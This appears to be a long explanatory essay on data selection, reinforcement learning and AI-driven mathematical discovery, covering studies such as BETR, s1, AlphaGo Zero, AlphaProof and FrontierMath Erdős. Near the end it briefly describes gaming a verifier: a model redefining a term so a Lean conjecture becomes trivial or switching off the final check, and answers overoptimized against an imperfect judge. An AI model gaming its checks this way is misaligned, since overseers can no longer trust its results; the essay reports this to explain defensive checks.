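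DCLM, another dataset from 2024, used a simpler classifier, trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from a mixture of forum explanations and model answers to instructions. Such a classifier uses only words and short phrases, so it can recognise the style of a clear explanation but not whether the explanation is true.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), also from Apple, compares filters by training over 500 models. The researchers' own method, BETR, selects pages that resemble test questions. They ranked 10 million web pages by similarity to practice questions from ten standard tests, trained a classifier to recognise the top 10%, and used it to score the rest of the collection. They kept the best-scoring 10% of all tokens.

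With BETR, models needed 4.7 times less compute to reach a given average score on the ten tests than with no selection, and 1.8 times less than with DCLM's classifier. Compared with no selection, BETR reduced the compute needed 10.4-fold on easy science questions but only 1.8-fold on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. This is probably because knowledge of science is concentrated in certain pages, while nearly any page gives practice with pronouns.

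Test scores from 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens show that part of the gain came from tailoring the training data to the test.

| Selection method | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, aimed at the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Without data selection, the score on the ten tests was 63.3. Selecting data to target those tests scored 1.7 points higher on them than using DCLM's classifier, but 2.1 points lower on other tests.

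Filtering also worsens a shortage of text, even though it saves compute. At Chinchilla's ratio, the number of training tokens grows as the square root of compute, so using 4.7 times less compute means training on about 2.2 times fewer tokens. But the filter discards nine tokens for every one it keeps, so a developer who filters would have to collect about 4.6 times as much text as one who trains on everything.

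### Why large training runs need looser filters

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that the best filtering threshold depends on how long training lasts. They studied models that learn to match images with captions, starting from 128 million pairs. A popular filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best fitted their images. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered pairs led the model trained on all pairs by an average of 7.5 points across 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the model trained on all pairs had overtaken it. By then the filtered-data model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, and further repetition added little.

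Sedova and colleagues found the same trade-off in language models. When they mixed scarce high-quality text with ordinary web text, documents ranked from just below the top 1% down to the top 10% eventually worked much better than the top 1% alone. After 30 billion tokens of training, loss on high-quality text was 2.33 with the broader selection and 2.80 with the narrower one.

Larger training runs can also justify a looser filter. In the BETR experiments, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% for training runs of 10^20 operations to 30% at 10^23, even though no text was repeated. Larger models seem able to learn from messy text that only hinders smaller ones.

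*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested the extreme case of this by training on raw web text. It compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of that sample. The strictest filter, DCLM's, kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered text was clearly a poor choice for a model with 15 million parameters, but models with 330 million or more did better on it than on any of the filtered versions if they were trained for long enough.

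A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better when the sample included extra web pages with their words in random order, unless the scrambled text was eight times as large as the original sample. A scrambled page about France still shows that "France" and "Paris" occur together. Strings of random letters did little harm to the larger models, which presumably learned to recognise them.

For all 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that no filter would beat RefinedWeb, a moderately strict one, at around 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite and ten times what they expect by 2030. The fitted rule from the BETR experiments suggests a much earlier change:

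share kept, in percent = 0.00004 × C^0.25

where C is training compute in operations. The share reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 operations, which the largest training runs have already passed. The two estimates differ partly because the BETR experiments used web text that someone had already cleaned and stripped of many duplicates, while Mohri and colleagues used the raw crawl. Both are also long extrapolations. The BETR rule may fail as the share nears 100%, and the best share rose much more slowly when the researchers kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer.

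If both are roughly right, a developer with a frontier budget should still remove obviously bad text but has little reason to keep only the best tenth of what remains. DCLM's filter leaves 3.8 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, about a ninth of what DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model. At that scale, the harm from losing so much text to a very strict filter would outweigh the gain in quality.

### Choosing the most informative examples

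This kind of filter raises the average quality of the documents. A more ambitious idea is to pick examples that each teach the model something new. In principle, this could avoid the power law under which extra data becomes less and less useful.

Suppose a reaction works below some unknown temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and a chemist tries temperatures at random. After n trials, the gap between the highest temperature that worked and the lowest that failed is about 200/n degrees, so narrowing it to 0.1 degrees takes about 2,000 trials. Most of the later trials fall outside the gap and add no information. If she instead tried the middle of the gap each time, every trial would halve it, and ten trials would be enough.

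*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a simple learner that sorts points into two groups. When it trains on n random examples, its error falls in proportion to 1/n. When it trains only on the hardest examples, those closest to the boundary between the groups, its error can fall exponentially with the number kept. Sustaining that exponential decline requires starting with an ever larger collection and keeping an ever smaller fraction of it.

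This saves training time, but it doesn't remove the need to collect data. With the results of all 2,000 random trials, the chemist could delete all but the two nearest the threshold and lose nothing, but she still had to run 2,000 trials to get those two. She can avoid most of the experiments only if she can choose each trial before running it.

The method also needs an accurate measure of difficulty. Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples with a rough first model. If its boundary was tilted 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brought no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46%. When data is scarce, keeping the easy examples works better, since a model that hasn't learned the basics gains little from exceptions. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that, in a similar simplified setting, keeping the easy examples is the best rule when data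 is scarce, and a slightly modified version of keeping the hard ones is best when data is plentiful.

In practice the gains were smaller. On several sets of labelled photographs, error fell faster than a power law over the range tested. On ImageNet, the largest set, about 20% of the pictures could be discarded without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example separately are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less, and so can't beat the power law.

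In language models, filtering has so far cut training requirements severalfold but has not produced a steeper scaling law. The best share of data to keep has also grown with scale, whereas Sorscher's theory predicts that it should shrink. One likely reason is that difficulty is a poor guide to value in web text, where phone numbers and garbled sentences are among the hardest things to predict. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, suggest another. In their simulations, keeping only hard examples beat keeping everything in just one of four cases, the one with plentiful data and correct labels.

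### Training on a thousand examples

Careful data selection has had its most striking results in the later stages of training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's reasoning models write out a solution to each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two smaller models could solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496, covering 50 subjects and favouring questions with long solutions.

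They used these to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems for secondary-school pupils, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, which differs from each of those scores by one problem. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random worked much worse.

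In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got 57.1% on the same test with 817 examples. They think the model had already learned the mathematics in pre-training, and that the examples only showed it how to apply it. They point out that Llama 3's pre-training included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 sample solutions in s1 were correct, which fits this explanation well, since the model can't have improved mainly by learning facts from them.

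Reinforcement learning can work with even less data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen mathematics model on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as with 1,200 problems. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that rewarding a larger Qwen model's answers at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the skill must already have been in the model. They did little for models from other families.

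Some of what the training brought out may have been memorized test problems. Another 2025 paper, *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the same Qwen model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each problem's text, but could complete none of the problems in a newer test.

Small datasets also work less well on problems near the limit of a model's ability. Dohmatob and colleagues collected results for a 32-billion-parameter model on only the hardest AIME questions.

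| Training examples | Score on the hardest questions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 28.4% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% |
| 114,000 | 47.9% |
| 1 million | 64.9% |

The examples came from different collections, which may explain the dip at 114,000, but the hardest questions still benefited from far more than a thousand examples. Few-example training therefore shows that a model can need very little data to use knowledge it already has. It is weak evidence about how much data a model needs to learn something its pre-training never covered, which matters more for new science.

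### How much "algorithmic progress" is better data?

Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same result. Forethought suspects that much of this gain comes from better data, but nobody seems to have measured the share directly.

The filtering experiments allow a rough estimate of how much data selection contributes to algorithmic progress. BETR appeared about a year after DCLM's classifier and cut compute by a factor of 1.8 on the ten tests. If algorithms improve about threefold a year, as in the estimate Ord cites, this would be about half of one year's progress, because gains multiply and 1.8 × 1.8 is 3.2. But when the researchers aimed BETR at other tests, its score on the ten was only 0.2 points above DCLM's. Data selection could therefore account for between almost none and half of that year's progress, depending on how closely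 developers match their data to the tests.

Data selection can't supply gains like this indefinitely. Going from no selection to BETR cut the compute needed by a factor of 4.7, which equals about 17 months of progress at a rate of threefold a year. Five years at that rate would bring a factor of 243. Other improvements in data, such as rewritten text or expert solutions, could have contributed more.

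Data probably mattered less in earlier years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tries to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They can account for a factor of 6,930 and attribute most of it to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, the design used in today's language models.

Whether progress comes from better learning methods or better data selection matters for forecasts because the two have different limits. A better learning method can be used on any data, even in a field with very little of it, while better selection from the web helps only with subjects the web already covers.

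### Flaws in the scientific literature

Scientific papers would pass almost any quality filter, since they are well written and full of technical detail. But many of them are wrong or incomplete in ways a classifier can't detect.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which Tim Errington and colleagues completed in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors. The team could repeat only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the typical effect in the repeat was 85% smaller.

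Unpublished results also distort the record. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the files of the FDA, the American drug regulator. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51%. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, journals published 11 in a form that made them look positive and three as negative or doubtful, and 22 never appeared. Someone who read only the journals would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%.

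More papers of the same kind would not correct this. Dohmatob and colleagues explain why with a simple model. The true answer to each question depends on which side of a boundary the question falls, but the training labels come from a boundary tilted by some angle. The share of wrong labels is the angle divided by 180 degrees, so a tilt of 18 degrees makes 10% of them wrong. With unlimited data, the learner reproduces the tilted boundary exactly and is still wrong 10% of the time, because a consistent bias does not average out as random mistakes would.

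The problem is smaller for established knowledge. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to exam questions in medical genetics. For each question, they found an average of 2.80 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. A model can learn from that majority, but a new finding may appear in only one paper, with no others to check it against.

Existing records already contain some corrections to published research. Turner's team found the missing antidepressant results in the regulator's files, and a model could combine such files with the journals. It could also learn to give less weight to small studies with surprisingly large effects. This might help it identify doubtful claims, but finding out whether a particular one is true often takes another experiment.

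### Learning reaction conditions from published papers

*Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (Wiktor Beker and colleagues, 2022) shows how these flaws can make a chemistry model fail even when the data is plentiful and carefully checked. The study looked at Suzuki coupling, a reaction that drug chemists constantly use to join two carbon-containing building blocks. The chemist has to choose a solvent and a base, among other things, and a good choice for one pair of building blocks may fail for another.

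The team assembled more than 10,000 published examples and trained models to predict the best solvent and base for a given pair of molecules. They tried simple and advanced neural networks and several ways of describing the molecules. None did significantly better than always suggesting the conditions most common in the literature.

The published examples lack the comparisons a model would need. Suppose 60% of papers use solvent A, mostly because it is cheap and every laboratory has it. A typical paper reports that A worked for a certain pair, but not whether solvent B would have worked better or which solvents failed. A model trained on such papers can learn which solvents chemists tend to choose, but not how the alternatives would have performed. Another 10,000 such papers would mostly add evidence that chemists often choose A.

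The test has the same weakness. If a model suggested B and B was better, the suggestion would still be marked wrong whenever the paper had used A. Comparing the models' suggestions with published choices therefore couldn't show whether the models had learned any chemistry. Beker's team also used specialised networks rather than large language models. A model trained on the theory of the reaction might make better suggestions, but someone would have to test them in a laboratory to find out.

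Several of the same researchers did something like this later in 2022. In *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling*, Nicholas Angello and colleagues had a robot run the reactions while a model chose which combinations to try next, favouring those that would most reduce its uncertainty. Every combination gave usable data, even when the reaction failed. The conditions they found doubled the average yield of a widely used standard recipe. The chemists had to generate new data themselves, but their well-chosen experiments succeeded where a much larger number of published ones had not, so better data did replace more data here.

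## Can learning from feedback take AI beyond human knowledge?

Angello's robot improved on the published recipe by learning from its own experiments. Reinforcement learning gives an AI model similar feedback on its own attempts. Silver and Sutton think AI needs such feedback to surpass people, as does bturtel, writing on the forum LessWrong.

The training loop is the one FutureHouse used for chemistry. The model attempts a problem several times, a verifier checks the answers, and training adjusts the model towards the better answers. Once the model solves nearly all of its problems, it moves on to harder ones.

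The problems can't be too hard, though, because the model has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in G attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^G. With a success rate of one in 10,000 and 16 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, so the model would almost never learn from the problem. If practice on easier problems raised its success rate to 5%, the chance would be 56%.

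### Go without human games

The board game Go is the classic proof that this loop can surpass human knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating about 160,000 games between strong human players. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*.

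For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability p_a to every legal move a, and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search guided by the network then explores about 1,600 continuations and produces better move probabilities, π_a. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is −1 or 1. Apart from a weight decay term, training adjusts the network to reduce

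(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a

The first part is small if the network predicted the winner, and the second is lowest if its move probabilities match those from the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better move probabilities to copy. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent also improves as it does.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. That margin overstates the harm done by starting from human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. DeepMind found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points, and a player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had most of the new design but began with human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89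 games to 11.

DeepMind also trained the same network design on human games alone. That network predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. A network that predicted a player perfectly would also predict that player's mistakes, so better prediction of human moves does not necessarily mean better play.

AlphaZero later applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. After four hours of training it was better at chess than Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time.

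These programs had to play a great many games to learn without human examples. In three days, AlphaGo Zero played about 30 times as many games against itself as the original AlphaGo had been given to imitate from human players. Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's skill. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won over 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained largely by self-play. The opponent won by steering KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged.

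Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly and play thousands of games at once. The computer can also tell who won by counting the board. Most research has neither a perfect simulator nor such an easy way to check results. Nobody can simulate a human body well enough to replace a drug trial, and it may take years to learn whether a drug prolongs life. Mathematics is much closer to Go because a program can check a proof.

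### Proofs as practice problems

AlphaProof, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and earlier results.

Mathematicians had written too few problems in Lean to train on, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language. It produced many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but they could still be used for training because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement as written, and Lean could check the result whether or not the statement matched the original problem.

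For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before returning to the originals. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school pupils, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the competition's hardest, which only five of 609 contestants fully solved. However, it took up to three days per problem, and people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

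### Open problems under controlled conditions

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so even a perfect score would not extend human knowledge. Open problems are a better test, if no one has already solved them. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, had missed.

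In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a longstanding belief about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

Individual successes don't show how often a model fails, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used a list of problems fixed in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from Erdős problems that were unsolved in August 2026, taking only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

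GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved another three in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. The table includes all of its attempts at those five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
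| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution under the standard budget. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes if n is large enough.

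The scores may well understate Astra's mathematical ability, because it also had to write each proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because nobody had yet formalised a deep result the proof relied on.

Progress since then has been rapid. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, whether by people or AI. Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

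### What people have checked since October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family settled one problem, the model solved about one in eleven. The rate could be higher, since OpenAI may have left out minor solutions, or lower if some proofs are wrong.

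A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

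Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. If that percentage applies to the 372 families, about 156 have one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, though some proofs probably contain errors, possibly serious ones.

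A Lean proof can be right without anybody understanding it. One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems in a reasonable time. The proof has a Lean certificate, but the day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

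Lean also can't check whether a formal statement captures the problem mathematicians care about. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten results that OpenAI released in August. A related difficulty arose with OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

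On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists compared the formal statement with the problem and accepted it on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they then published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they don't claim to fully understand.

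The evidence that AI systems can find mathematics unknown to people is therefore strong, even if many of the unformalised manuscripts turn out to be wrong. The evidence about how the systems learned to do this is much weaker, because they were trained on human text as well as by reinforcement learning.

### New abilities, or more reliable old ones?

*Spurious Rewards*, the study in which random rewards greatly improved a Qwen model, suggested that reinforcement learning sometimes only brings out skills the model learned in pre-training. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem it solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

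Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set, and that reinforcement learning raises this chance to 60% on seven-tenths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one good answer, but the untrained model solves more of the problems if it has enough attempts. In this example, training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

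Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts and could solve nearly every problem that the trained version could.

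Some of those late successes could be luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue's team checked some of the reasoning by hand and saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess rarely passes the tests. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an AIME answer only if another model also judged its reasoning correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tried.

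Longer training on more varied problems also changed the result. For *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest, and pass@128 fell on some mathematics tests. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), by Fang Wu and colleagues, found that when allowed many attempts, ProRL's model and others like it generally lost more solvable problems than they gained.

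Experiments with invented skills give a clearer answer because the researchers know what the model has seen before. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up functions for rearranging strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that applied two functions in a row. The model learned to combine pairs it had not practised and to apply three or more functions in a row. Training it on correct written solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. Here, feedback taught the model a skill that examples had not, although the skill built on functions the model already knew.

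Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) also trained models on artificial problems and controlled everything in the pre-training data. Reinforcement learning added ability only when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model. After this training, the model could apply a skill in a different kind of setting if about 1% of the pre-training data came from that setting, but not if almost none did.

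Together, these results suggest that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations of existing skills if the practice problems are hard enough, but that short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable. Pass@k is a poor test of whether an ability is new. An untrained Go network gives some probability to every legal move, so with unlimited attempts it would play a perfect game, but nobody would conclude that AlphaGo Zero could play Go before its first game. For practical purposes, a model has gained a new ability if its chance of finding a proof rises from one in a trillion to one in ten.

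### What the systems took from people

No system has mastered mathematics without human data, as AlphaGo Zero mastered Go. DeepMind pre-trained AlphaProof on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it on human proofs written in Lean. Astra also learned from human text, and Adamczewski and Bloom gave it an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Every formal proof on their benchmark could use the definitions and theorems in Mathlib, a large library written mostly by volunteers.

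Some of the new results continue specific human work. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The other half of the problem is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten sees no comparable earlier work to build on for that half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

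Scientific American quotes a mathematician's complaint that OpenAI's publicity for another result, on a problem in group theory, overlooked two recent papers by humans that had laid the groundwork for it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

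Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so relying on it doesn't make these results less new. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it before. These cases show that feedback has so far extended the human record in mathematics without replacing it. The systems needed very little new human data because much of the knowledge they used had been in print for decades.

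### Will hard, checkable problems run out?

A model learns most from problems it solves about half the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This variance is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but only about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. A model therefore needs new problems as it improves.

Mathematics has plenty of difficult problems left, but a model can't learn from the ones it never solves. Bloom's website listed 652 unsolved problems in August 2026, and Adamczewski and Bloom mention another benchmark with 492 open conjectures about number sequences.

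Models can also come up with their own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a pre-trained model invent programming puzzles, solve them, and run the code to check its answers. They rewarded it for inventing puzzles that it could solve some of the time. Its scores on mathematics and programming tests rose about as much as those of similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model also chose some of the questions in the October manuscripts, because the questions were so specialised. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, Infobae reports.

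So a shortage of problems that can be stated in Lean seems unlikely, but finding problems that matter may be harder. Lean can check an answer to any well-formed question, but it doesn't score whether the question was worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma, an intermediate result, is often much harder than proving it.

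The verifier also has to withstand a model that learns to exploit its weaknesses. Even in Lean, a submission could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or switch off the final check. The Erdős benchmark therefore uses a separate program that compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy and rechecks the whole proof from scratch. Years of work on Lean made such checks possible, and few other fields have anything comparable.

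### Fields without a verifier

Solutions to some engineering problems are nearly as easy to check as proofs. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has language models propose changes to a program, runs each version and builds on those that score best. It found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Much AI research can be checked in a similar way because a training run produces a loss or a test score, though the largest runs take months.

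Where no program can score the answers, developers often train a second model to imitate human judgement. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured how this goes wrong. They generated many answers to each question, picked the one that an imperfect judge liked best, and scored it with a better judge. The quality of the chosen answers followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection had moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. Quality improves until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls, even though the imperfect judge's scores keep rising. Judges trained on more comparisons did better, so a field without a verifier still needs human data, now to train the judge.

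Developers can also have experts write down what a good answer should contain. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria. Such criteria can also serve as rewards in training. They could make a model more thorough than any single doctor, because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. But the model would earn no reward for being right where the doctors are wrong.

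Skills learned in fields with checkable answers may still help in other fields. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on mathematics, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating written solutions. The reinforcement learning version kept or improved its skills in other subjects, while the imitation version lost some of its general ability. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested transfer more widely, with 92,000 problems from six fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved with training in other fields, but logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables required training on those specific tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that transfer works best in subjects that pre-training covered well.

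Better general reasoning could help a model notice a flaw in an argument or design a drug trial. But the model would still have to learn from the trial whether the drug works, and a trial gives far slower and noisier feedback than Lean does when it checks a proof.

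## How much could be discovered from the existing record alone?

If experiments are slow, a system could save time by learning more from existing experiments and observations. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a short story to argue that a great deal more could be learned from them.

In the story, stars begin to brighten or dim, about one every second, and the people of a slightly cleverer Earth record the changes as ones and zeros. The flickering stops after seven weeks and 4,194,304 changes. The message is half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photograph. Ten years later, physicists have a theory that the message is a picture of objects in a world with five dimensions of space. More pictures follow, one every decade, and by the fifth the physicists can predict the next one almost exactly.

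Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations far from efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still favor Newton's theory.

### What an ideal reasoner could learn

Suppose that exactly one of 1,048,576 hypotheses is true and that all are equally likely. If half of them predict "yes" for some observation and half predict "no", the result eliminates half. Twenty observations that each split the remaining hypotheses evenly leave only one, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Forty would be enough for a trillion hypotheses. A yes-or-no observation can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

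In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a reasoner that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs count for more, and then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the observations best. In 1978 he proved a limit on its mistakes:

Σ E[(m_t − p_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Here p_t is the true probability that the next bit will be a one, and m_t is the reasoner's estimate. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The sum includes the expected squared error of every prediction the reasoner ever makes.

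The proof is short:

1. The true program is one of those the reasoner considers, with a weight of at least 2^(−K). The reasoner therefore gives any sequence of observations at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true program gives it.
2. Measured as loss, the reasoner's total expected disadvantage against someone who knows the true program is at most K × ln 2.
3. For each prediction, the squared error is at most half of the expected disadvantage on that prediction.
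4. Adding up all the predictions gives the limit.

If a 1,000-bit program describes the source of the observations, the reasoner's total squared error is at most 347, however long it watches. On average, it would make at most 34,700 predictions that were off by ten percentage points or more. At one prediction a second, those would add up to less than ten hours, though they needn't all come at the start.

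Nobody can build this reasoner, because it would have to know which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and no general procedure can determine that. Even a search limited to programs of exactly 100 bits would have to cover about 10^30 programs, roughly 2,000 times the number of arithmetic operations in the largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite.

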